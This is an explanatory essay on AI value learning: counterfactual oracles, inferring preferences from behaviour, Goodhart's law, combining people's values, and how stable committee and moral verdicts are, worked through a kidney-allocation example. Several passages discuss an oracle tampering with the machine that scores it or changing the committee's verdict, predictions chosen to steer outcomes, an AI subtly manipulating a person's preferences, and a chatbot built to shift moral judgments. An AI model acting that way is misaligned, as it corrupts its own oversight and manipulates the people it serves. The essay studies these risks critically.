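where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the quantity it has to forecast, and *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of *F*, such as the squared error with a minus sign in front. Since only erased answers can earn anything, the best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result in terms of cause and effect: what happens in the world where people read the answer has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing it.

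Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would earn 6 with nobody reading the prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. When people read that answer, the company earns 7.8 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6). An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to answer 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 is also 10.5. In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for the ones people read.

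A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is useful for a committee, because the service wants to know what the members would decide without the AI's influence. An investor, by contrast, might be annoyed to read 6 and then see 7.8. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment and decision theory, pointed out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that this is the same idea as Christiano's. When an answer is erased, the case becomes a training example. Dai adds that the people who supply the label may see the question, but the AI's answer must not affect what they say, a condition that is easy to miss in counterfactual oversight.

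Christiano's scheme can easily violate this condition, because the AI acts on its forecast at once and the committee may give its verdict weeks later. By then hospitals are already using the new kidney rule, so the members can infer what the AI predicted, and some may hesitate to overturn it. To prevent this, the service would have to delay the decision in the sampled cases or hide it from the committee, which is hardly possible with a national rule. A committee that never meets cannot read the forecast, but the "time" in Steiner's Committee(time, proposal) still matters. If the AI forecasts how people will judge the rule in five years, the answer may depend on whether they have lived under it. The AI can avoid this by forecasting how they would judge the rule today, before anyone acts.

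*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) drops the real erasures, much as Steiner drops the real meetings. Erasures occur only in the "planning world", the model in which the AI works out its answer. No real answers have to be thrown away, but the quality of an answer then depends on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads that answer.

### Objections to counterfactual oracles

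A commenter in the discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* objected that rare erasures make learning slow. An oracle that receives a reward of zero almost every time gets little useful feedback and might learn the wrong lesson from the zeros. Another commenter suggested skipping the update in those cases, training the model beforehand, and using the random sample only to keep it up to date. This seems a good solution for a committee predictor, which could learn from past decisions and then receive ten new verdicts a day.

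Training on past decisions can leave it unclear what a model has learned to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes oracles that predict what will happen in the real world from oracles that predict what would happen in a counterfactual one, and considers which kind training on historical data would produce. If every past committee voted before such forecasts existed, both kinds would fit the record equally well. Their predictions would differ only once committees began to read the forecasts.

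The design also assumes that the people concerned see no other forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question whose answer was erased, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. A commenter on Dai's post noted that separate groups could accidentally create this problem if each erased its own oracle's answers but read everyone else's. Committee members would create much the same problem if they asked a chatbot about the proposal the night before the review.

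The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised the more basic objection that a capable enough oracle might, instead of answering well, tamper with the physical machine that computes its score. Dai first replied that the risk should be small if the machine only stores the answer and measures its distance from an independent label, but came to think during the discussion that the problem was harder. Training might produce a model that tries to match the true label, or one that tries to get a good score by any means. As long as neither has a chance to tamper, they give the same answers, so their scores would not reveal which one training had produced. Even a model that does try to match the label might do so by changing the label, which in counterfactual oversight is the committee's verdict.

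## Learning values without assuming that people are consistent or agree

Even an accurate forecast of a committee would not supply the robust notion of values that Steiner asked for. "Robust" could mean at least three things here:

- *Robustness to modeling* means that different reasonable ways of describing the same person lead the AI to the same action. One description of the member who changed her mind treats her morning vote as her real view and her afternoon doubt as a lapse, and another treats the doubt as her real view.
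- *Robustness to framing* means that the result does not depend on a person's mood or on how someone words the question.
- *Robustness to disagreement* means that the AI can act sensibly for a group whose members want different things, even if each member is perfectly consistent.

A method can achieve one of these and fail at another. If twelve people hold firm and opposite views about waiting time, the AI may learn each person's view perfectly and still have to choose between those views. When a patient decides about his own surgery, there is no disagreement between people to resolve, but he may answer differently when the surgeon quotes the death rate instead of the survival rate.

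### Why behavior does not reveal goals

It might seem that an AI could learn what someone wants by watching her for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this fails even if the AI can predict everything she will ever do. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which scores each action by how much she wants it, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behavior. Her skill, biases and mistakes all belong to the planner. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and π her behavior, then

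*p*(*R*) = π

The AI sees π and has to work out *R*. Suppose a committee member approves the new kidney rule, and let *R* score approval at +1 and rejection at −1. Here are three explanations of her vote:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| *R*: approval +1, rejection −1 | Takes the option with the highest score | Approves |
| −*R*: approval −1, rejection +1 | Takes the option with the lowest score | Approves |
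| Nothing: both options score 0 | Approves whatever the scores are | Approves |

A rational person with reward *R* and an anti-rational person with reward −*R* act alike in every choice, not only in this vote, because reversing both the goal and the way of choosing cancels out. No further observation could tell them apart. But an AI that tried to give the person what she wants would do opposite things depending on which explanation it adopted. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where two theories that make identical predictions are equally useful for predicting, whichever is true.

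Preferring the simplest explanation may not help the AI work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both parts adds only a couple of minus signs, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. The explanation on which she wants nothing is among the simplest, because it adds almost nothing to a description of her behavior. A reasonable explanation has to include how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, based on informal arguments, that a preference for simplicity would favor explanations that nobody believes. Their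 results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, a notion that nobody has defined precisely.

Asking her what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behavior that all three explanations can account for. Yet people judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as acting sensibly, and that these cannot come from observation alone. For example, almost everyone assumes that others are not systematically trying to get the opposite of what they want.

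That assumption rules out the anti-rational explanation but doesn't settle harder cases. When the committee member balks at the story of the 68-year-old, it may be because she cares about people who have waited. Or the vivid story may have distracted her from other patients she would care about just as much if someone described them. Both explanations can fit every vote she casts, and reasonable people disagree about which to assume.

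This limits what Steiner's predicted committee can do. The proof assumes that the AI can predict behavior perfectly, and the AI still cannot tell goals from errors. It could therefore predict how the committee would vote after any reading list, but could not tell which of those votes reflects what the members want.

### Steiner's theory of values

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts from 2021, Steiner goes further and denies that there is a hidden fact for the AI to find. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure hard. For example, a 100-question test might predict how much students know until a school does everything it can to raise the scores and ends up teaching those 100 answers and little else.

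People often apply the law to AI by supposing that humans have true values, *V*, and that the AI learns an approximation, *U*. If the AI optimizes *U* powerfully enough, it will probably find situations that score well on *U* and badly on *V*. No learned approximation is perfect, so on this argument value learning looks hopeless.

Steiner objects that humans have no *V*. A person is a physical system, and anyone who infers her preferences has to choose how to model her. This includes choosing how to interpret her saying different things at different times, how to treat conflicts, and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never met. Different choices give different values, and he thinks no set of choices is uniquely correct. He compares a statement such as "she likes bananas" to the ideal gas law, which physicists use to predict how some gases behave under some conditions but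 don't consider fundamental.

Some attributions are still better than others. Steiner calls a preference *competent* if attributing it to someone helps predict her behavior in many contexts without complicating the description much. The committee member's wish for patients to live longer is probably competent in this sense. Her view of exactly how much a year of waiting should count is much less so if it depends on which argument she heard first.

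Competent preferences can still conflict, as when someone wants both to eat bacon and to stay slim. Steiner would have the AI settle such conflicts by learning people's meta-preferences, which include preferences about how others model them. For example, he likes dancing and the taste of sugar, but he would reject an AI's conclusion that he should never go dancing so that he could stay at home and eat sugar all day. A person may also regard one of her habits as an addiction and not want the AI to count it as a preference.

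Without *V*, we have to state Goodhart's law by comparing models of a person with each other. Strong optimization can drive one model of the person's values away from the rest, so Steiner wants the AI to stay where reasonable models roughly agree. He calls this region their *domain of validity*. Suppose an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine score a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the other scores it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that averaged the scores would serve the meal. Steiner would have the AI give more weight to the pessimistic scores.

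The same caution could matter in medicine. A drug might, for example, make dialysis patients perfectly content to stay on dialysis and no longer want a transplant. A model that equates their good with their satisfaction would rate the drug very highly, while a model based on their earlier wishes would rate it very badly. An AI following Steiner's advice would not use the drug.

Steiner says this caution would make no sense if one model were true and the AI merely did not know which, because the AI should then average the models, weighting each by its probability. I think this overstates how much the existence of true values matters. When an AI picks the best-looking of many options, it tends to pick one it has overrated, and an AI that corrects for this will distrust extreme scores whether or not true values exist. Steiner agreed in a discussion of one of the posts that this correction keeps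 the AI close to its training data. So someone who believes in true values could accept much of his practical advice.

### Circularity and unavoidable novelty

The theory is circular, because an AI cannot learn how people want it to model them without already modeling them in some way. Steiner admits this in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the series, and writes, "I think that's acceptable." People who revise their own values also have to start from the values they have. But the result depends on the AI's initial model, so two AIs that start with different models of the kidney committee could both follow the theory and arrive at different rules. It is not clear that the theory provides a way to tell which was right.

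He also says that the theory is not a sketch of a solution to alignment. His list of unsolved problems covers most of what an engineer would need to know:

- how to find models of people as agents with goals inside an AI's much larger model of the world
- how to compare preferences when the models describe the world in different terms
- how to turn what people say about being modeled into changes in the learning procedure
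- what kind of feedback the AI would need from people, and how to make it practical to collect
- how the AI should use the values it infers to make plans.

One commenter on the series replied that Steiner had shown only that true values are hard to infer, not that there are none. The commenter added that Goodhart's law doesn't depend on true values existing, because optimizing an approximation is risky even when there is a right answer to approximate, and the problem may be worse when there isn't one. Steiner answered that he was mostly opposing the habit of judging an AI against a utility function that people are assumed to have. The two views differ less in practice than they seem to, since nobody can check an AI against *V* today even if *V* exists. But someone who believes in *V* can hope that better methods will eventually converge on it.

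A comment on *Goodhart: Endgame* raised a more practical difficulty. The future differs from the past, so sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI to invent new technology. Steiner had said that he would not trust his own judgment of very strange situations and would want an AI to avoid them. That works when there is a familiar alternative. But once surgeons can transplant kidneys from gene-edited pigs, leaving a patient on dialysis means withholding a treatment that did not exist before, so both options are partly new. The advice is most useful against an AI that seeks out bizarre extremes, which the commenter also considered dangerous, and less useful for ordinary technical change.

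### Armstrong's utility function

Stuart Armstrong developed a more constructive research agenda from his result with Mindermann. In it, he tries to combine everything a person values at a given time into one *utility function*, which gives every possible state of the world a single score. He agrees with Steiner that the AI constructs this function instead of discovering it.

The agenda avoids the impossibility result by looking inside the person's head. Armstrong starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons that someone makes in her own mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Counting these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption, and he presents it as one. The AI would then work roughly as follows:

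1. It finds out what she prefers, partly by asking hypothetical questions that are short enough not to change her mind.
2. It gives each preference a weight that reflects how strongly she holds it, with less weight for preferences about extreme situations.
3. It groups similar preferences and extends them to cases she has not considered.
4. It lets her meta-preferences raise or lower the weights. If she wants to be more generous, her generous impulses count for more.
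5. It adds up the results.

Armstrong wants a utility function because utility functions tend to be stable when an agent can modify itself. He expects human preferences to become fixed fairly soon, and would rather combine them deliberately than let them drift until they settle. Steiner called the two approaches "super similar" but said he had avoided the word "utility" in his series. He was more interested in new techniques that would let an AI learn the whole structure of its models of people.

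A utility function always implies how much of one thing is worth how much of another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes this because some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them both. A committee member might care about years of life and about keeping promises to patients who have waited, and deny that any number of years equals one broken promise. Armstrong's procedure would still calculate an exchange rate between the two from her other answers, and she might object to being modeled this way.

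If an AI tells someone what she really prefers, he writes, she will almost inevitably answer "no!" He suggests involving her in constructing the function so that she is more likely to accept the result. He adds that if the function seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences toward it. Such manipulation goes well beyond the AI paternalism that worried Bridgers, and it is a good reason to let a real committee reject what a value model recommends.

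### When people disagree with each other

Even with a perfect model of each person, the AI would still need a way to decide what to do for all of them. Ordinary training on human feedback already resolves disagreements, usually without anyone choosing how. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effect of *hidden context*, which is anything that influences a rater's answer but is missing from the model's training data, such as who the rater is, their mood, or the instructions they followed.

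In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while students who need the grant to pay for college lose a lot.

They proved that standard training ranks options by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. Here it means an option's average chance of being preferred when raters compare it with the other options. It measures how often people prefer an option, but not how much they care.

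The kidney committee can show what goes wrong. Let rule A be the AI's proposal, which gives more weight to years of life. Rule B does the same but protects patients who have already waited more than five years. On a scale from 0 to 1, the members value the rules like this:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of members | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% of members | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If each member votes for the rule she values more, A wins by 60% to 40%. A model trained on these votes in the standard way would also rank A higher. But A's average value is 0.60 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0), while B's is 0.94 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1), because most members only slightly prefer A and the others think it is as bad as a rule can be. A perfect predictor of the vote and a perfect model of every member's values would therefore recommend different rules.

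More votes would not reveal the averages. Suppose instead that the 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0, while the 40% valued A at 0.9 and B at 1. The vote would be the same, but A would now average 0.96 and B only 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by averages from comparisons alone, however many it collects. Developers would need other evidence, such as ratings of how strongly people feel, but people can exaggerate those. People can also misreport comparisons. Under a Borda count, a supporter of A can help it by ranking B below rules that she considers worse.

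### Choosing how to combine people's values

Choosing B because it has the higher average is a value judgment. It assumes that a strong preference should count for more than a weak one, and that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's. In this case, the conclusion does not depend much on the exact scale. If each point of the minority's values counted only *w* times as much as a point of the majority's, B would still win as long as 0.4*w* > 0.06, or *w* > 0.15. But no measurement gives the right value of *w*. Someone who thinks that every member should have equal influence, regardless of how strongly each member feels, can reject the average altogether.

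In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong discusses adding up people's utilities, weighted by intensity. One of his concerns is that many preferences are about how other people live, such as a wish to spread one's religion. Suppose the 40% disliked rule A only because it would help patients of another faith. The averages would be the same, but few people would want those preferences to count. In his agenda, Armstrong considers removing preferences for harming others before adding up the rest, but someone would then have to make another judgment about which preferences to remove.

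Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, which at least keeps the disagreement visible by having the model learn a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful. The model had no information about which instructions a rater had followed. When it was trained on both groups' ratings together, the observable features of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone. The drop indicated that a factor missing from the model's data was influencing the ratings.

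They then tried a cautious rule, which judges each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, they counted how often each method scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one. Standard training did this on 25.1% of the prompts. One version of the new method did it on 32.1% when it used average scores, but on only 13.4% with the cautious rule, so learning a range did not by itself produce the improvement; the cautious rule did. With that rule, the method was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness than standard training (66.2% compared with 68.2%). The test is only indirect evidence about people who disagree morally, because the conflict in it was between two sets of instructions.

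Learning a range does not solve the kidney case by itself. One version of the method describes each option by an average and a spread, and predicts that the option with the higher average will win most comparisons. A 60–40 vote for A would therefore still give A the higher average. If the AI had the members' actual ratings, the cautious rule would choose B, whose lowest score is 0.9, over A, whose lowest is 0. But this rule can let a small group with extreme views block something that nearly everyone else wants.

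*Jury learning* handles disagreement by predicting each rater's answer separately and letting the developer decide whose predicted answers count. If the transplant service used a jury that matched the committee, A would win again, but if half the jurors had to come from the group that opposes A, the vote would be tied. The method is close to Steiner's predicted committee, except that the jurors don't discuss anything. Its main advantage is that someone has to state openly who is on the jury.

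*Social choice theory* is the study of rules for combining individual preferences or votes. Researchers who apply it to alignment choose the combining rule explicitly. They can check whether each rule protects minorities, rewards lying or changes its result when someone adds an irrelevant option. The theory can show that some attractive properties are incompatible, but people still have to choose which to give up.

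### Using verdicts as evidence

A value model and a predicted committee can work together if the AI treats verdicts as evidence about values, not as their definition. Steiner's series supports this approach. In it, he warned against defining good as whatever a particular group of people would say yes to, because an AI searching for the most positive reaction may find proposals that exploit the group's weaknesses. An AI that models people as fallible can at least represent the difference between a good rule and one that people call good.

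Suppose the AI starts with a 50% probability that committee members would stand by a kidney rule after hearing the best case on each side. Suppose also that the committee approves 80% of the rules its members would stand by and 40% of the others. If the real committee approves the rule, the probability rises to 67% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4)). If the AI only predicts that the committee would approve, and it correctly predicts 90% of approvals and 90% of rejections for both kinds of rule, the probability rises to 64%.

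Now suppose the committee has read only a brief by the rule's supporters, and would approve 95% of the rules its members would stand by and 85% of the others. Its approval raises the probability that they would stand by this rule only to 53%, even if the AI forecasts that approval with certainty. Predicting how the same members would vote after reading different briefs could help, because a verdict that stays the same across fair briefs is stronger evidence than one that changes. The AI would still need a standard for which briefs are fair. The members' meta-preferences could help set it, since they may have views about what they should read before anyone takes their votes seriously.

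A predictor that learned from the verdicts of 50 past committees can apply what it learned to thousands of new drafts, but running more forecasts adds no new facts about what people want. A 51st real meeting might add some, and the best time to hold one is probably when the value models disagree or when the predicted ratings for a rule are widely spread. Using the AI's confidence to decide when to meet could miss such cases.

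In the case of rules A and B, the AI predicts that A will win the vote, but it also estimates that most members would lose little by accepting B while the others would gain a great deal. It can put B on the agenda, show the members both findings and let them vote, so it does not have to decide which finding should prevail.

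## Whether a committee has one verdict to predict, and whether that verdict settles what is right

Whether the kidney committee prefers rule A or rule B may depend on who its members are, what they read and the order in which they hear the arguments. Steiner raised this against Bridgers and colleagues as a reason to doubt that "accuracy" has a single target, but it also affects his own proposal. An AI that forecasts Committee(time, proposal) can at best forecast the odds of each verdict if the same proposal could get either one.

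How much this matters depends on how often verdicts change. They can change because different people sit on the committee, because the same people feel differently a week later, because of what the members read and discuss, or because of how the chair counts the votes.

### When two committees judge the same case

The organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, have twice sent some submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 they picked 10% of the papers at random for this. Each committee had its own reviewers, who read and discussed the paper, and its own chairs, who recommended accepting or rejecting it. None of the reviewers or chairs knew that a second committee had the same paper.

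Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Had they accepted papers at random at their actual average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 882 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which the analysis counts as agreements. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the 764 papers that received two verdicts.

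Many of these papers were close calls. The organizers asked the chairs about the splits and received answers on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper could have gone either way, in 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. But in 24 cases the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite verdicts, so a unanimous vote does not guarantee that another committee would agree.

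Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, which is closer to the kidney committee's task than judging technical merit. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this partly to reviewers' uncertainty about what they were supposed to flag, so clearer instructions might have increased the overlap.

The 2014 experiment was smaller but had similar results. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of 166 papers, two committees both accepted 22, both rejected 101 and disagreed on 43 (25.9%). Cortes and Lawrence also analyzed about 6,000 reviewer scores from the whole conference. After correcting for reviewers who generally score high or low, they estimated that half of the remaining variation came from qualities of the paper that reviewers judged similarly,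 and half from each reviewer's own opinion.

A kidney committee of twelve people who spend two days on one rule might be more consistent than conference reviewers, who are volunteers with other work to do. A conference also has room for only some of the good papers, so many of its decisions fall near the cutoff. But the committee might instead be less consistent, because experts in a field share standards that surgeons, patients and ethicists may not.

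### How well a predictor could do

*Self-agreement* is how often two independent committees, or one committee asked twice, give the same verdict on the same case. Suppose a committee approves a particular case with probability *q*. Two such committees both approve with probability *q*² and both reject with probability (1 − *q*)², so

self-agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

The best predictor knows *q* and always forecasts the likelier verdict. It is right with probability

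max(*q*, 1 − *q*)

| Chance of approval (*q*) | Two committees agree | Best predictor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 99% |

At *q* = 0.8, a predictor that always forecasts the usual verdict matches a committee 80% of the time, while a second committee matches the first only 68% of the time. The second committee does worse because it reaches the unusual verdict in one case out of five, and then it usually differs from the first.

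An AI does not need superhuman insight to forecast a committee's decisions better than another committee would. This is good news for predicted review, but it also makes the achievement less impressive. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees agreed on 77.0% of papers. Forecasting "reject" for every paper without reading any would have been right 77.3% of the time, but useless for choosing papers.

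Self-agreement doesn't determine exactly how well a predictor could do either, because *q* differs from case to case. An overall self-agreement of 77% could arise if 54% of cases were certain to come out one way and the other 46% were coin tosses. The best predictor would then also be right 77% of the time. It could also arise if every case leaned about 87 to 13 one way or the other, in which case the best predictor would be right 87% of the time. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to send at least some of the cases to more than two committees.

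### Asking the same people again

The two NeurIPS committees had different members, so the experiments don't measure how much individuals change their own minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of the ratings on a seven-point scale changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint.

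A change of mind isn't necessarily a fault, since the person may have thought of a better argument during the week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this in a third round and found few. People who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, whereas a reasoned change should tend to last. Participants who said they had changed their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for only about 17% of the shifts between the first two rounds. Some of the other shifts may be measurement error, because people don't always take a survey about hypothetical trolley cases as seriously as a real decision.

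Two studies tested the same thing with kidney allocation. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared in every session. In one of these repeated pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight, dependents and ability to work. Participants split 53% to 47% on this pair, and on average each person gave the answer they chose most often 86.4% of the time.

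In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their usual answer on 12–14% of the controversial choices but on at most 1% of the uncontroversial ones. All but five people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because on the controversial pairs people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. People changed their answers most often when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally.

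In the follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people completed three to five sessions and changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time, again more often when a case involved more trade-offs. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should probably trust their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of people's choices cannot show which explanation is right, because they do not include people's reasons. This is a practical case of what Armstrong and Mindermann proved about goals and errors.

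Both studies used lay people and hypothetical patients, and both measured individuals. A committee could be much steadier than its members if their changes cancel out, but that depends on how close the vote is. Suppose each member of a committee of eleven departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, independently of the others. If nine members usually favor the kidney rule and two usually oppose it, the committee approves it 98% of the time, and two votes by the same people agree 96% of the time. If six usually favor it and five oppose it, the committee approves it 64% of the time, and two votes agree only 54% of the time. So a committee has something close to a single verdict on lopsided questions, but it may not have one on closely divided questions, even if its membership stays the same.

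### How reading and discussion move a group

Steiner's objection is that one reading list or discussion can reliably lead a committee to approval and another to rejection. Random wavering would be a fairly mild problem, because the AI could forecast the odds of approval.

Even a short summary of other people's opinions can change someone's moral judgment. In an experiment in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 people judged two moral dilemmas, saw a display about how others had judged them, and then judged them again. When the display showed how divided the others were, 15.9% of judgments weakened, compared with 5.3% in a control group. When it showed how certain the others were, 10.6% weakened. The displays also strengthened some judgments. A transplant service that tells its members how earlier committees voted is therefore probably influencing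 their votes, even if everything it tells them is true.

Discussion can move a whole group in one direction. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative. Groups from each city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. In a working paper on the experiment, Sunstein and colleagues add that opinions within the groups became more alike, so each group would have looked more settled, while the gap between the cities widened.

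Juries can end up far from their members' initial views. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* notes that when juries award punitive damages, the sum tends to be far higher than the median juror wanted before deliberating. An AI that surveyed the jurors beforehand and predicted the median answer would usually predict too low an award.

But discussion does not always push people to extremes. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small moderated groups and questions experts. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 of these polls and finds no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform, or to adopt the views of their socially advantaged members. If anything, the groups became slightly more moderate. Sunstein (2000) accepted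 that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and attributed this to the setting, where the briefing materials present competing claims about facts and values.

The changes can still be large. In one deliberation that Colorado Politics (2026) describes, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Fishkin attributes the drop to participants learning that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. If he is right, the later figure looks more accurate in an ordinary sense, because people had corrected a factual mistake. Bridgers could fairly cite such a case against Steiner, since not every effect of a reading list is arbitrary.

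The two kinds of study differ in who took part, what they read and how moderators ran the discussion, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reading. It does show that "what people would say after deliberation" is an incomplete description. Discussion could make a kidney committee of mostly surgeons more confident in the rule, but might not do so for a mixed committee with a balanced briefing. The committee function therefore needs the members, the briefing and the discussion format as inputs too, and forecasting a verdict cannot establish which choices of these are right.

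A lasting verdict doesn't necessarily show that the settings were right either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Someone who tested only whether participants kept their new opinions could have mistaken the chatbot's influence for settled conviction.

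### The same opinions can give opposite verdicts

Even if the committee members' opinions never changed and the AI knew all of them, the committee might still have no single verdict, because the outcome can depend on which question they vote on. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

Suppose the transplant service approves a new rule only if it is both safe for patients and authorized by law. All three members of a small committee accept this test and apply it correctly:

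| | Safe? | Authorized? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Patient | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote directly on the rule, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on each condition separately and pass the rule when it meets both, they approve it, because one majority finds it safe and another finds it authorized. Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority also rejects the rule.

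Voting on the conditions gives the service reasons that it can publish and apply to the next rule, while voting on the conclusion avoids imposing a rule that most members think it would be wrong to adopt. Voting on the conditions can also lead members to answer dishonestly. The lawyer, whose real objection is legal, can block the rule by claiming to find it unsafe. An AI that knew only her sincere opinions would then predict the wrong verdict.

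A cleverer voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that, for linked questions like these, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

- it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member
- it gives every member the same influence
- it treats every question in the same way, deciding each one only from the members' answers to it
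- it always produces a complete and consistent set of answers for the group.

When a committee votes on the conditions, it no longer treats every question alike, because its members' opinions on the final question don't count. A committee can reasonably accept this, but someone has to decide to accept it.

Mock juries show how much the wording of the question matters. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, two of four mock juries found the defendant guilty and two did not. One of the juries that returned "not guilty" included three jurors who said they believed she was guilty but thought the evidence was not strong enough for a formal verdict. A predictor that asked those three jurors whether the defendant did it, and treated the answer as their verdict, would have been wrong. The study was about how jurors respond to 3D-printed models of bones and was not designed to measure agreement,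 so the even split is weak evidence about juries in general.

### Evidence of the right answer, or what makes it right

Even if the transplant service fixes the members, the briefing and the voting procedure, and the AI correctly forecasts that the committee would approve the rule every time, the rule could still be wrong.

Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that if two conference committees both chose papers by counting each paper's references, they would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They add that when mistakes are unavoidable, some inconsistency may be useful, because it prevents the same kind of paper from losing every time. If every member of a kidney committee underestimated how hard dialysis is, their agreement would be similarly unhelpful.

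Perhaps the right rule is the one a committee would approve if its members knew all the facts, vividly imagined every patient's situation and made no errors of reasoning. This claim can be understood in two ways. The ideal committee's verdict might be *evidence* of what is right, as a good doctor's diagnosis is evidence of a disease that the patient has regardless of what the doctor thinks. Or the verdict might *make* the rule right, in which case the ideal committee could not be wrong. Socrates raises a version of this question in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

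Steiner hopes to reduce moral questions to predictions about people, which would be easiest on the second view. If ideal approval is what makes a rule right, an AI that can predict ideal approval can find out what is right. On the first view, the AI's predictions would be very good evidence of what is right, but it would still need some reason to think that ideal judges reliably approve the right rules.

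Roderick Firth gave a classic version of the second view in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his account, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake or passion that would distort the judgment, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth excludes moral facts from the observer's knowledge because including them would make the definition circular.

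Firth's definition refers to "any" ideal observer, so it gives an answer only where all such observers would react alike. If some would approve of the kidney rule and others would disapprove, the rule is neither right nor wrong under the definition. Nobody has shown that knowledge and impartiality alone would make normal people agree about how much a year of waiting should count.

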